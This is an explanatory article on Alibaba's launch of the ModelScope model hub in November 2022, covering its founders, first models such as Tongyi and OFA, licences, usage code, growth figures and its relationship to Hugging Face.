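# The founding and launch of ModelScope in November 2022

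## Who launched ModelScope, and what was announced in Hangzhou?

ModelScope (魔搭社区, or Moda Community) is a Chinese website where people can search for AI models, try them in a browser, download them and adapt them to their own work. Alibaba, the e-commerce and technology group, announced it on 3 November 2022 in its home city of Hangzhou, at its cloud computing division's annual conference. Most of the first models came from Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy. Some later accounts name a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, as co-founder.

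A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the program does its task well on example data. One early model on ModelScope turns portrait photographs into cartoons, and nobody had to write rules for how to draw each facial feature.

Training a large model from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing power, so developers often start with a pre-trained model, which someone else has already trained on a large dataset. They can use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to suit a particular task. For example, a firm that handles paper invoices could fine-tune a general text-recognition model on a few thousand of its own invoices.

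All of this depends on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Alibaba and most news reports call these models "open source", a looser use of the software term, since the publisher may keep the training data and code private. A model hub is a site that stores models with their descriptions and lets users search, test and download them. The largest is Hugging Face, run by an American company. ModelScope is also a model hub, and it has a page on Hugging Face where it writes of "joining hands" with the older site.

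### The organisations

Alibaba Cloud, founded in 2009, rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Citing the research firm IDC, Alibaba Cloud (2022) said in its press release for the launch that Alibaba was China's largest provider of public cloud services by revenue in 2021. The cloud business still brought in only 9 per cent of the group's revenue, according to Qu's report *Alibaba Cloud rolls out more than 300 AI models* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

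Researchers at DAMO Academy, the group's research institute, had spent the previous five years developing most of the models in the first catalogue, in fields such as image analysis, language and audio.

The China Computer Federation (CCF) is a membership society for people in computing. It publishes a magazine for its members with Harbin Engineering University (China Computer Federation, *Computing Magazine of CCF Launched May 2025*, 2025). Its open-source committee draws members from universities and companies. A CCF conference handbook from November 2022 lists a researcher at the National University of Defense Technology and an open-source specialist at Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals, as members.

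### The announcement of 3 November

Alibaba Cloud opened its yearly showcase, the Apsara Conference (云栖大会, or Yunqi), on a Thursday in 2022 by announcing ModelScope. It described ModelScope as an open-source "Model-as-a-Service" (MaaS) platform with over 300 ready-to-use models. MaaS is the company's name for offering models as ready-made services. It sits above two older layers of the cloud business, renting out computers and renting out tools for programmers.

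Alibaba Cloud also announced that day that it was making its main products "serverless". The provider of a serverless product adds and removes capacity as the load changes, and customers pay for what they use rather than renting a server of a fixed size that may sit idle. Alibaba Cloud applied this to three of its database services, PolarDB, AnalyticDB and ApsaraDB RDS. It promised that capacity could adjust in as little as one second, and that internet businesses would save half their costs on average compared with traditional databases. More than 20 of its products already worked this way. The company also announced an upgrade to ODPS, its system for analysing very large datasets, and the Wuying Cloudbook, a laptop that draws computing power from the cloud.

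Jeff Zhang, president of Alibaba Cloud Intelligence, as the division was then known, spoke at the conference. The Hong Kong version of the release, Alibaba Cloud's *阿里雲推出 ModelScope開源模型即服務平台及全新解決方案促進商業創新* (2022), gives his name as Zhang Jianfeng (張建鋒). His quoted remarks are about cloud computing in general. He said it had changed how companies organise and sell computing resources, and that serverless products would make new technology easier for customers to adopt. Neither version quotes him on ModelScope itself.

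Zhou Jingren, then a vice president of DAMO Academy, answered questions about ModelScope for Alizila, Alibaba's news outlet.

### A cloud platform or a research community

Alibaba gave two accounts of who was behind ModelScope on the same occasion. In the headline of its press release, it said its cloud division was launching a platform and promised customers "business innovation". Alizila reported that DAMO Academy had "unveiled a free hosting platform", and its interviewer asked Zhou why DAMO was building a community.

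The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Alibaba Cloud's release credited DAMO with the models, called ModelScope a community as well as a platform, and presented the launch as part of DAMO's efforts to make technology "transparent and inclusive". Zhou, speaking for DAMO, pointed out that developers could run the models on Alibaba Cloud's computers. Together, they describe a joint project inside one group, with the institute supplying most of the models and the cloud division supplying the computers.

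Still, the emphasis matters, because a research institute that gives away its work is doing something different from a cloud company that gives away models its customers may then pay to run on its machines. Qu took the second view, describing the launch as the latest effort to win corporate clients for the cloud division while weak consumer spending and stiff competition were hurting the group's e-commerce business. Qu was writing for a newspaper that Alibaba owns, so this commercial reading probably does not reflect hostility to the company.

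Over the following year, Alibaba stopped mentioning DAMO in its account of the launch. Zhou was already chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud Intelligence by April 2023, when the company introduced its language model Tongyi Qianwen. In that announcement, carried by the Australian news agency AAP as *Alibaba Cloud Unveils New AI Model to Support Enterprises' Intelligence Transformation*, the company wrote that Alibaba Cloud had launched ModelScope the year before. Alibaba's news outlet, Alizila, interviewed Zhou again for ModelScope's first anniversary, in *Q&A*. Zhou said that Alibaba Cloud had conceived the idea of Model-as-a-Service and then launched ModelScope, and did not mention DAMO.

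So Zhou changed posts sometime between November 2022 and April 2023. It is less clear whether responsibility for the website moved at the same time. There may never have been a formal transfer, because the launch press release already named the cloud division as the launcher.

Sources outside the company also differ on whom they credit with ModelScope. *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), a China Daily article republished by the Shanghai Municipal Government, treats it as Alibaba Cloud's platform. *Nanjing Hosts AI Talent Summit 2026 and ModelScope Developer Conference* (2026), from the trade body CCPIT Nanjing, still credited DAMO in March 2026. In *魔搭社区2周年*, a report for the news site Huanqiu, Li (2025) called Zhou personally the community's initiator (发起人).

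### The China Computer Federation's part

Other accounts add a partner from outside Alibaba. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* that the "CCF Open Source Development Technology Committee" and Alibaba together initiated ModelScope in November 2022. This is ModelScope's own report, published in April 2026 under a programme of the World Internet Conference (the Zhou among its authors is Zhou Bo, not Zhou Jingren). Dou (2026) gave a similar account that month in a People's Daily article, *Hangzhou emerges as a hub for open-source AI innovation*. A few months earlier, Hangzhou Municipal Government's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) had credited the CCF without mentioning a committee.

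In November 2026, *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, said Alibaba "founded and operates ModelScope" and left out the federation. The wording is the reporter's, attached to a quotation from Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, and could be shorthand. Both descriptions would be roughly true if the federation lent its name to the founding while Alibaba built, paid for and ran the site.

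Alibaba Cloud named no co-founder in its English or Hong Kong launch release, and Zhou Jingren named none in the interview. But the releases and interview were aimed largely at readers outside mainland China, many of whom would never have heard of the federation, so the omission is only weak evidence that the committee joined later.

The China Computer Federation held its China open-source conference online on 5 and 6 November 2022, two days after the announcement in Hangzhou. The conference handbook lists more than twenty sessions, none with ModelScope in its title. One session was an afternoon on open-source AI communities, with eight talks that covered Baidu's PaddlePaddle, the OpenI community and the Linux Foundation's AI projects, among others, but not ModelScope. Alibaba did take part in the conference, as Wang Jingyu, the head of its open-source office, sat on the opening morning's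 panel. ModelScope's absence from the programme is suggestive at most, because the organisers would have drawn it up before Alibaba made its announcement and may not have been free to mention ModelScope.

The only contribution from the committee that these accounts establish is its name. When Dai and colleagues, Dou and the Hangzhou government credit the federation, they do not mention money, staff, seats on a governing body or models from the committee's members. Dai and colleagues also do not list the committee among the research partners for their report, who include Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and Baidu's ERNIE team. The committee may have done more, and even its name could have been useful to Alibaba, which wanted its rivals to put their models on its site.

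The committee's name appears in two forms. In its handbook, the federation calls it 开源发展委员会, the Open Source Development Committee, and Dou's English matches this. The Chinese edition of the ModelScope report, *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), has 开源发展技术委员会, which adds a word meaning "technology" or "technical". The handbook is the federation's own document and dates from the week of the launch, so the shorter name is more likely the one used then. The longer one could reflect a later change of name or a mistake.

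### The site before November

People were using ModelScope by the summer of 2022, before Alibaba Cloud called it "brand new" on 3 November. The best evidence is InfoQ's *开源一夏 |ModelScope* (2022), a user's guide that a member of the site's writing community posted under a pen name on 15 August. The writer registered an account on modelscope.cn and opened an online notebook, a web page for writing and running code. The writer first tried DAMO's cartoon model on a photograph, which failed because the notebook could not reach a file on the writer's own computer. The model worked with a picture from the web. A second DAMO model, for smoothing skin in portraits, kept failing until the writer switched to a machine with a graphics processor.

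The guide includes computer logs of these attempts, dated 12 August 2022. The site was therefore working, with registration and downloadable models, almost twelve weeks before the announcement.

In an undated post on SegmentFault, a Chinese site for programmers, Alibaba Cloud also invited people to try ModelScope and write about it, with prizes including AirPods, handbags and phone credit. The link in the post contains the tag "maas2022". The post describes ModelScope in nearly the same words as the August guide, including the promise of "flexible, easy-to-use, and low-cost" services for AI developers of every kind. The guide's writer may have been taking part in the campaign, which would suggest it ran in the summer, but may instead have copied the description from ModelScope's site.

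ModelScope's code repository on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, was created on 25 July 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. A repository can stay private for months after its creation, so this date shows only that work was under way in July. The index also records an analysis of the code on 4 November, the day after the announcement, which would fit a public release at the launch.

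TechNode gave an even earlier date in August 2023, when it reported that ModelScope had passed 2 million developers since its establishment "last June". It was relaying a Chinese newspaper's report of remarks by Ye Jieping, an Alibaba vice president. Because the site was running by August 2022, "last June" must mean June 2022 at the latest, but the date could refer to an internal start or a limited trial as easily as to a public opening. Zhou said in the launch interview that individual developers had already contributed a few dozen models. Like the August guide, this suggests that the site was in use before launch day.

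ModelScope's staff still date it from November 2022. In their June 2025 newsletter, excerpted on Alibaba Cloud's page *入驻ModelScope,一起魔搭吧(内附多项开发者权益)*, they looked back on a "green" (青涩) first release that month.

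## What did the first catalogue contain, and how could a developer use it?

Alibaba announced ModelScope with over 300 models from DAMO. In Alibaba Group's English press release, *Alibaba Cloud Launches ModelScope Platform and New Solutions to Lower the Threshold* (2022), the company described more than 150 models as "state-of-the-art" (SOTA), which it defined as globally recognised as the best at a given task. These were probably among the 300, although the wording could also refer to a separate group.

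Alibaba published two different counts of the models from independent developers. In English it said there were "dozens". Alibaba Cloud's Hong Kong release gave 10多個, which means more than ten and normally fewer than twenty. Zhou told Alizila "a few dozen", which fits the English figure, but both may come from the same English draft. On either count, DAMO had built the large majority of the catalogue.

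### The "state of the art" label

Alibaba's announcement called 150 models state of the art but gave no tests, scores or dates to support the claim, so nobody could check that number from it.

Alibaba's researchers were more careful in their papers. One model Alibaba named at the launch was OFA ("One For All"), which works with both images and text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *OFA*, tested it on captioning photographs from MSCOCO, a standard dataset, using a score that rises as the model's captions come closer to those written by people. The largest version scored 154.9, against 145.5 for the best earlier model in their comparison, and had reached the top of the test's public ranking by 31 May 2022.

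OFA was the best published model at one task but slightly behind at another. Its second-largest version sorted 85.6 per cent of photographs correctly into a thousand categories, while its rival BEiT got 86.3 per cent right. A single label for the whole model doesn't show this difference, and it goes out of date as soon as someone publishes a better result.

The 150 labels are fair evidence that DAMO was doing competitive research, but they are not an independent ranking, because Alibaba applied them to its own models. The number is also less surprising because the catalogue included models for tasks as narrow as smoothing skin in portraits, which may have few competing models.

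### Tongyi, the image generator

Alibaba singled out two large models at the launch. Tongyi, with five billion parameters, makes pictures from written descriptions in Chinese or English. (It is a different model from the later Tongyi Qianwen.)

The start-up news site Cyzone has a copy of the model's ModelScope page, *通义-文本生成图像大模型-中英文-通用领域*, which explains how Tongyi works. One network turns the description into a list of numbers. A second network uses that list to predict the numbers that would represent a matching image. Three diffusion models then draw the picture, each starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time until an image remains. The first makes a picture 64 pixels square, and the other two enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels square.

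The developers trained these parts separately on public image collections, including LAION-5B, a set of billions of captioned pictures from the web. To save computing power, they trained the last enlarger on random 256-by-256-pixel patches instead of whole pictures.

They also reported that Tongyi could not draw legible text and had trouble with complicated arrangements of objects. It worked less well in other languages than in English because most of its training text was English, a drawback for a leading model on a Chinese site. Their evidence of quality was a single measure of how well pictures match their descriptions, on which Tongyi scored 0.28, slightly above the 0.275 for Google's Imagen.

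### OFA, one model for several tasks

Alibaba said OFA had six billion parameters and excelled at captioning images and answering questions about them. Earlier models often had a separate component for each such task. Wang and colleagues avoided this by giving OFA every task in the same form, as an input with a written instruction and an output the model produces piece by piece.

To get a caption, a user gives OFA a photograph and the instruction "What does the image describe?" One part of the model converts patches of the photograph into lists of numbers, and another does the same for the words. The model processes both together and writes the caption one word, or part of a word, at a time. To ask about the photograph, the user replaces the instruction with a question. When the researchers gave OFA a fantasy picture and asked what a red-roofed building looked like, its output was "a mushroom".

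The same method covers tasks whose answer is not a sentence. OFA's vocabulary includes words, codes for positions in a picture, and codes for small pieces of an image. If a user asks which region a phrase refers to, the model produces four position codes that mark two opposite corners of a box.

Because every task has this form, the researchers could train OFA on all of them with one formula:

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, s)

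Here x is the input, s is the instruction, and y₁, y₂, … are the pieces of the correct answer. P is the probability the model assigns to the next correct piece, given the input, the instruction and the preceding pieces. L is small when these probabilities are high, so training adjusts the parameters to reduce L. The team used about 20 million public image-text pairs, while a rival model, SimVLM, was trained on 1.8 billion.

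Wang and colleagues also reported that small changes in the wording of an instruction could drastically change OFA's performance, so users might have to try many versions to find a good one.

The paper covers five model sizes, from 33 million to 930 million parameters. It gives no results for the six-billion-parameter launch model that Alibaba announced, which was more than six times as large as the largest of these and may well have been better.

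### Downloads and licences

Anyone could try Tongyi in a browser, but nobody outside Alibaba could download it. According to a notice on its page, the model was available only as an online trial, the ModelScope programming library could not run it, and users could not train it. Downloads were to follow in a later version. Proginn's *通义-文本生成图像大模型-中英文-通用领域* (2024), a copy of the page from 31 July 2024 on a site for freelance programmers, still included the notice. At the launch, Zhou had said only that Tongyi was "available to test online", which was accurate.

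It is less clear what people could do with the largest OFA. Zhou called it "accessible", which could mean that people could download it or just try it. OFA-Sys, the OFA team's page on GitHub, offers downloads of the five sizes in the paper but nothing larger. The team's list of its models on ModelScope has only "large" and "distilled" versions. (A distilled model is a small one trained to imitate a larger one.) The six-billion version may have been for online use only, like Tongyi, or the lists may be incomplete. The model's licence is also uncertain.

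Smaller models were easier to get. ModelScope says on its Hugging Face profile that people can download most of its models without an account. It wrote this when the catalogue had passed 700 models, so the proportion at launch may have been different.

Licences varied from model to model. Proginn's *OFA图像描述-英文-通用领域-蒸馏33M* (2024), a copy of the page for a small OFA captioning model, gives the model's licence as Apache 2.0. That licence lets people use, change and share a work, even commercially, if they keep the required notices. Proginn's copy of the Tongyi page gives the same licence, but it was of little use because nobody could obtain the weights. The licence for a later video generator, ModelScope's *text to video ms 1.7b*, forbids commercial use and sharing altered versions. The ModelScope library is under Apache 2.0, according to Ecosyste.ms, but that covers only the code, not the models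 people run with it.

So Alibaba's phrase "open source" did not fit the whole catalogue. Alibaba even called Tongyi and OFA "proprietary" in its English release, but this may be a loose translation. The Hong Kong version uses 自研, which only means that Alibaba developed them itself.

### From the browser to a program

A developer would normally start with the free trial on the website. On the page for the small OFA captioning model, visitors could upload a picture and get a description within an advertised three seconds.

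The site's interface was only in Chinese at the launch, although Alibaba had addressed its announcement to developers around the world. Even the page for this captioning model, which produces English captions, was in Chinese. Developers who could not read Chinese could still use a model in their own programs, but they first had to find its name. Zhou told Alizila that he hoped to add other languages to the site.

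The developer could then run the model from code, either in an online notebook on Alibaba's machines or on their own computer. ModelScope provided a Python library, a package of ready-made code, for this. One example in its documentation divides a Chinese sentence into words. Chinese has no spaces between words, and many words have two or more characters, so a program often needs to find the boundaries before it can do anything else with a text.

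The example has three lines. ModelScope (2026) still includes it in its current guide, though with a different name in place of `split_words`:

```python
from modelscope.pipelines import pipeline
split_words = pipeline('word-segmentation', model='damo/nlp_structbert_word-segmentation_chinese-base')
split_words('今天天气不错,适合出去游玩')
```

The first line loads a function called `pipeline` from the library. The second gives this function a task and the name of a DAMO model, and stores the resulting tool under the name `split_words`. The library downloads the model if it is not already on the computer and prepares it for use. The third line passes in a sentence meaning "The weather is nice today, good for going out". The result is the same sentence with spaces between the words:

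今天 天气 不错 , 适合 出去 游玩

The `pipeline` function handles several steps that the developer would otherwise have to program. In ModelScope's original *chinese word segmentation* code, it first removes any spaces and converts each character into a number. The model then gives each character a label that shows whether the word continues or ends there. In 今天 ("today"), the first character gets a "continues" label and the second an "ends" label. The function uses these labels to group the characters into words, then joins the words with spaces.

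This example almost certainly predates the launch. ModelScope's *quick start*, an early installation guide, uses the same sentence and shows the same result. The guide is for release 0.2 of the library and has no year, but it labels this the "630" version and lists Windows and Mac support as expected by "730". These look like dates, 30 June and 30 July, and 2022 is the only year that fits, because version 1.0 came out that November. The guide's command doesn't name a model, but the original code made the same DAMO model the default for this task.

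Installation was harder then because release 0.2 worked only on Linux with one version of Python, and users had to download part of it from Alibaba's own server. The earliest version in the package list published with ModelScope's current guide dates from 7 December 2022, after the launch, so developers may still have depended on that server at launch.

Three lines of code also depend on a lot of other software. The chip designer Arm ran the same model successfully in January 2025 for a tutorial, *ModelScope - an Open Source Pre-trained AI Models Hub*, although by then the output was a list of words instead of a sentence with spaces. That August, a beginner reported in *关于Pipeline官方示例的问题* (xiaomizhg, 2025) that the official example failed in ModelScope's own ready-made setup, apparently because one of its components was too old.

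### Fine-tuning

A developer whose texts were full of medical or legal terms might then want to fine-tune the model. ModelScope's current guide shows how to fine-tune a language model of 1.3 billion parameters to write Chinese poetry. The developer loads a collection of Chinese poems, sets how many times the model goes through them (ten in the example) and starts the training with one command.

ModelScope was still building support for fine-tuning at the launch. Proginn's *OFA文字识别-中文-网络场景-base* (2024), a copy of the page for an OFA model that reads text in images, lists fine-tuning support as added in November 2022 and requiring version 1.0.2 or later of the library.

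Many models still lacked support for fine-tuning months later. In February 2023 ModelScope added 51 models with version 1.3.0 of the library, and its release notes mark only 11 of them as ready for fine-tuning. Developers who had the weights for the others could have written their own training code, but the library was supposed to save them that kind of work.

Once the model worked, they could run it on Alibaba Cloud, on another company's cloud or on their own machines.

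### How much memory the large models needed

An ordinary computer was enough to run a small model. Arm ran the word-segmentation example without a graphics processor, the kind of chip developers normally use for large models. Arm's tutorial requires a server with 16 gigabytes of memory.

A model the size of the largest OFA was a different matter. A computer has to keep the parameters in memory while the model runs, and each one takes 2 bytes in a common format:

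6 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 12 billion bytes, or about 12 GB

Many desktop graphics cards in 2022 had 8 or 12 GB of memory. The weights alone would fill a 12 GB card, leaving no room for the calculations.

Training takes several times more memory. One common method stores 16 bytes for each parameter. Two are for the parameter itself and two for the direction in which to adjust it. The other 12 are for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the adjustments. Not counting memory for the training examples, six billion parameters need 96 GB, which would fill three of the 32 GB graphics processors that the OFA team used for some of its work.

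Fine-tuning required a lot of processor time as well as memory. OFA-Sys reports that fine-tuning OFA to answer questions about images took 32 high-end graphics processors about 36 hours, or more than 1,100 hours of processor time. The instructions are for the version with 470 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the launch model. The team was trying to match the best published scores, but a small firm could have settled for a shorter run on fewer machines.

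Developers can also save memory by leaving most of a model's parameters unchanged and training a small set of new ones. This greatly reduces the extra memory needed for training, but the computer still has to hold the original 12 GB of weights. Four image models that ModelScope added in February 2023 demonstrate such methods.

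## What was the community meant to achieve, and how far has it done so?

Zhou made the case for ModelScope at its launch by telling Alizila that AI research takes a lot of computing power and data and a good algorithm, and that many small companies and research institutes lack these. ModelScope let them take a working model, fine-tune it and run it on Alibaba Cloud's computers.

This is a good argument, though it works better for data and algorithms than for computing power. A pre-trained model's weights already reflect the data and algorithm used to train it, so anyone who downloads the model benefits from both. But fine-tuning still takes computing power (more than 1,100 processor hours in OFA's case), and running the finished model takes more for as long as people use it. A small firm with a free model therefore mainly lacks computing power, which Alibaba Cloud sells.

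### Free models and rented computers

Zhou was open about this connection. He also acknowledged that customers could take the models elsewhere, which limits how much free models can tie them to Alibaba. Alibaba presumably expected many to stay because staying was convenient.

Alibaba's results that year fit Qu's view that it launched ModelScope to win corporate clients. In the June quarter, its cloud division grew faster than any other part of the company, while the group's gross sales barely changed from a year earlier.

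A year later, Zhou told Alizila that MaaS worked as a business by letting corporate customers use the models, including some for particular industries, together with Alibaba Cloud's computers and tools. Customers who come for the models are also likely to buy the use of the computers and tools. Alibaba had started a partnership programme that April to develop models with firms in fields such as petrochemicals, electricity and finance.

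Alibaba gave away only some of its models. It had released the weights of two versions of its language model Tongyi Qianwen, or Qwen, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Zhou recommended the smaller one to firms that wanted to save money. He said people could use the newest version, Tongyi Qianwen 2.0, through Alibaba's website and app, but did not mention a download. A firm could start with a small free model and later move to a larger one that only Alibaba could run.

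It is hard to tell how many users became paying cloud customers, because Alibaba's usual growth figures for ModelScope cover only models, users and downloads. The answer matters increasingly to the company, which by July 2025 was planning to spend more than 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, according to the China Daily article republished by the Shanghai Municipal Government.

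### A Chinese site for developers everywhere

Alibaba announced ModelScope as a global project rather than a Chinese version of Hugging Face. Alibaba Group offered the models to "global developers and researchers" in its English release, Alibaba Cloud used the same phrase in Chinese in Hong Kong, and Zhou spoke of "global communities". None of these statements mentioned a need for a specifically Chinese hub, though Alibaba may have made a more national case to readers at home.

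In practice the site served people who read Chinese until Alibaba Cloud added an English version in June 2024, nineteen months after the launch. Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud Launches English-language Version of Open-Source AI Model Hub ModelScope* (2024) reports that the company announced it at a computer vision conference in Seattle. The site would "now" give developers worldwide access to over 5,000 models, including some from the Chinese start-ups Baichuan and Zhipu. The word "now" suggests that Alibaba had not kept its promise to global developers until then.

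A year later, Li reported that ModelScope had users in 36 countries. In November 2026 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the number at 239 countries and regions, according to Xinhua. The international standard for country codes has only 249 entries, and a few are uninhabited islands, so Alibaba was probably counting every place with at least one user. It may have used a stricter test in 2025. Neither number measures how many users live outside China.

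### The growth figures

Alibaba or ModelScope supplied nearly all the figures for the site's growth, even where a newspaper or city government published them. One count comes from *The Next Wave*, a report on AI developers that ModelScope produced in late 2025 with the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The most recent count is in Wang Kai's 2026 article for the state-run China Economic Net, *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation*.

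| Date | Models | Users or developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | over 300 | – | Alibaba Group |
| April 2023 | – | 1 million | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| Late 2023 | over 2,300 | over 2.8 million | Alizila |
| June 2024 | over 5,000 | over 5 million | Alizila |
| June 2025 | over 70,000 | 16 million | Li |
| Late 2025 | over 120,000 | – | Zhihu and ModelScope |
| January 2026 | over 140,000 | over 20 million | Hangzhou Municipal Government |
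| April 2026 | over 170,000 | over 25 million | Dai and colleagues |
| November 2026 | over 120,000 | over 33 million | Wang Kai |

The catalogue has grown greatly. A single issue of ModelScope's newsletter from mid-2025 listed 2,662 new models, more than the whole site had held in late 2023. Many of the additions are variations on existing models. *中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架”* (Guancha, 2026), a commentary from a Chinese news site, reports that by March 2026 over 34,000 models on ModelScope, about a fifth of the total, were adaptations of Qwen.

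The model count in the last row is probably old, which would explain the apparent loss of 50,000 models in seven months. Wang Kai gave it along with a figure of over 5,500 "MCP services", which connect models to outside tools, and Zhihu and ModelScope had published both numbers about a year earlier. His count of nearly 23,000 applications, about 95 per cent of them by individual developers, matches what Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2025 (TechNode, 2025). ModelScope could have deleted many models in 2026, but it would be a strange coincidence if that had brought the total back to the old figure. The figure of 33 million developers, by contrast, comes from Tsai's speech that week.

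A smaller problem is that the 200-fold growth claimed for the catalogue at ModelScope's developer conference in June 2025 does not match the starting point Li gave, "100+" models. Growth from 100 to 70,000 would be 700-fold, and even from 199 it would be about 350-fold. Song (2025) covered the same conference for a trade newspaper in *阿里云CTO周靖人：开源开放是模型生态发展的核心驱动力* and gave the starting point as over 300. That figure matches the launch announcement and makes the growth about 230-fold, so "100+" was probably a slip.

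The user figures are harder to interpret. Alibaba called the 2.8 million people it counted in late 2023 "active developers" without defining "active", and has since used "users" and "developers" more or less interchangeably. A registered user may have opened an account and never come back. But people can download most models without an account, so the count may leave out some users.

ModelScope must also be using "developers" loosely. Zhihu and ModelScope put the number of software developers in China at 9.4 million at the end of 2024. Six months later, ModelScope claimed 16 million developers of its own. Foreign users could explain some of the difference, but the total almost certainly includes many students, hobbyists and others who do not write software for a living.

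### The block on Hugging Face

In 2023 Hugging Face became hard to reach from mainland China. Users reported problems in May, and by 12 September at the latest they needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that can get around such blocks. L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives these dates in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*. Hugging Face confirmed the access problems to Matsakis (2023), in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*, and said it could do little about government regulations. The authorities' reason is unclear. L-Squared thought a likely reason was that Hugging Face offered models that did not comply with China's new rules on generative AI, in force since 15 August.

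The block on Hugging Face in China should have helped ModelScope. L-Squared expected researchers at companies and universities to keep their access, since they often have legal VPNs. It expected individual programmers and beginners to suffer most, and these were people ModelScope wanted to attract. L-Squared also described draft rules that would stop companies offering AI to the public from training on material blocked in China, including Hugging Face's datasets.

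The blocking of Hugging Face in September 2023 had little visible effect on ModelScope's user growth. ModelScope had 1 million users in April 2023, 2 million at the end of July, 2.8 million by about November and 5 million the following June, a gain of roughly 300,000 a month both before and after the block. Growth accelerated sharply between June 2024 and June 2025, when the total rose by 11 million, but by then Hugging Face had been inaccessible for a long time. The popularity of new Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, seems a better explanation for that rise.

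Downloads, by contrast, accelerated. ModelScope had recorded over 45 million by the end of July 2023, about nine months after launch, and passed 100 million by its first anniversary about three months later. Existing users may have switched their downloads from Hugging Face, but Alibaba's release of the first Qwen weights in August 2023 would also have increased downloads, and the totals do not separate the two causes.

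Hugging Face has remained the more important site internationally. Guancha noted that ModelScope had more users, 25 million to Hugging Face's 18 million, but argued that developers around the world still go to Hugging Face by default. Chinese companies almost always put new models on ModelScope, and add GitHub and Hugging Face if they want attention abroad. Zhipu released its GLM-5.2 model on both ModelScope and Hugging Face in 2026.

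The numbers for Alibaba's own models support Guancha. In August 2026 Hugging Face had 151,448 adaptations of Qwen, over four times the number on ModelScope in March. Hugging Face was gaining up to 210 a day, so it would have had about 120,000 in March, still more than three times ModelScope's total. This is a better comparison than user numbers because it counts work that people published. It favours the site with the larger foreign audience, but that was the audience Alibaba addressed at the launch.

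The block may have widened since then. In *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, users reported that they could no longer reach the part of the site where people host demos of their models.

### Small firms and universities

ModelScope's own survey is a better guide than total user numbers to whether the community helped the small firms and universities that Zhou had in mind. Of the 10,252 people whose answers Dai and colleagues used, 42 per cent worked for small or medium-sized companies, 26 per cent for large ones and 11 per cent were students. The team had approached over 200,000 users, so the respondents were a small and probably enthusiastic minority. The survey had no separate category for university researchers, who may have chosen "government and public institution" (7 per cent).

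In November 2025 Wu, the chief executive, said that over 20.7 per cent of ModelScope's developers came from teams of fewer than 50 people, and that 13.7 per cent worked independently. *The Next Wave* gives the same percentages for 554 survey respondents, some of whom Zhihu and other sites had recruited. Wu was almost certainly quoting that survey, which is weak evidence about the millions of people on ModelScope.

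The evidence is better on data and computing power, two resources Zhou said small organisations lacked. The site had over 1,500 Chinese-language datasets in June 2024 and nearly 30,000 datasets of all kinds by April 2026. Dai and colleagues reported that ModelScope had given away over 100 million hours on graphics processors. That would cover nearly 90,000 training runs like the OFA team's, if the processors were equally powerful. Shared among 25 million users, however, it comes to about four hours each, which is plenty for trying out a model or fine-tuning a small one. Anyone with a larger project would soon have to find another computer or pay for one.

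Zhou had also hoped that users would contribute models in return. Dai and colleagues wrote that 96 per cent of respondents were ready to share what they built from the community's resources, but only 46 per cent were "very willing". The others wanted incentives or said it would depend on the conditions.

Individual successes are easy to find but harder to credit to the website. Xinhua described a former employee of a large technology firm who built a hotel-booking program alone in eight months at ModelScope's shared workspace in Hangzhou. Tsai cited a non-profit group in Uganda that used Qwen to build a model covering 68 African languages. Zhou had argued that shared models would make this kind of work possible, but the group could have downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face.

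### Is ModelScope neutral?

Zhou told Li in 2025 that ModelScope had been an "open, neutral, non-profit organisation" from the start. Alibaba had not used the words "neutral" or "non-profit" in its launch releases, and neither had Zhou in his interview.

The best evidence for ModelScope's neutrality is that Alibaba's rivals publish there. In 2023, L-Squared thought Chinese companies seemed reluctant to put models on a competitor's hub. By mid-2025, ModelScope's newsletter was listing new models from Baidu, Tencent and Google. Dai and colleagues later counted over 1,000 contributing companies and institutions, including DeepSeek. When Li asked why competitors were willing to appear together, Zhou said that creators upload their own models and the platform does not interfere.

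This shows that rivals find the site useful, but they need little trust in Alibaba to use it, because they can publish the same weights elsewhere. The newspaper page with Song's report also has short items about the new Baidu and Tencent models. The Baidu item lists Baidu's own site and Hugging Face among the download sites, and the Tencent item lists GitHub and Hugging Face. Neither mentions ModelScope, although both models were there.

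A stricter test would be whether Alibaba favours its own models in search results, on the front page or when it gives out free computing. Zhou said that developers find good models without the platform's help. That may well be true, but outsiders would need Alibaba's data to check it.

"Non-profit" is harder to defend, because Alibaba, a listed company, operates the site. ModelScope itself may make no money, which is perhaps all that Dai and colleagues meant by "non-profit operation". But Zhou had presented it in 2023 as an example of MaaS, which Alibaba was selling to corporate customers. The free site could lose money and still benefit Alibaba by bringing in business.

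Hugging Face used to have the better claim to independence because no single technology company controlled it, although Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Intel had all invested in it. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. The US Justice Department is reviewing the deal, which is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026).

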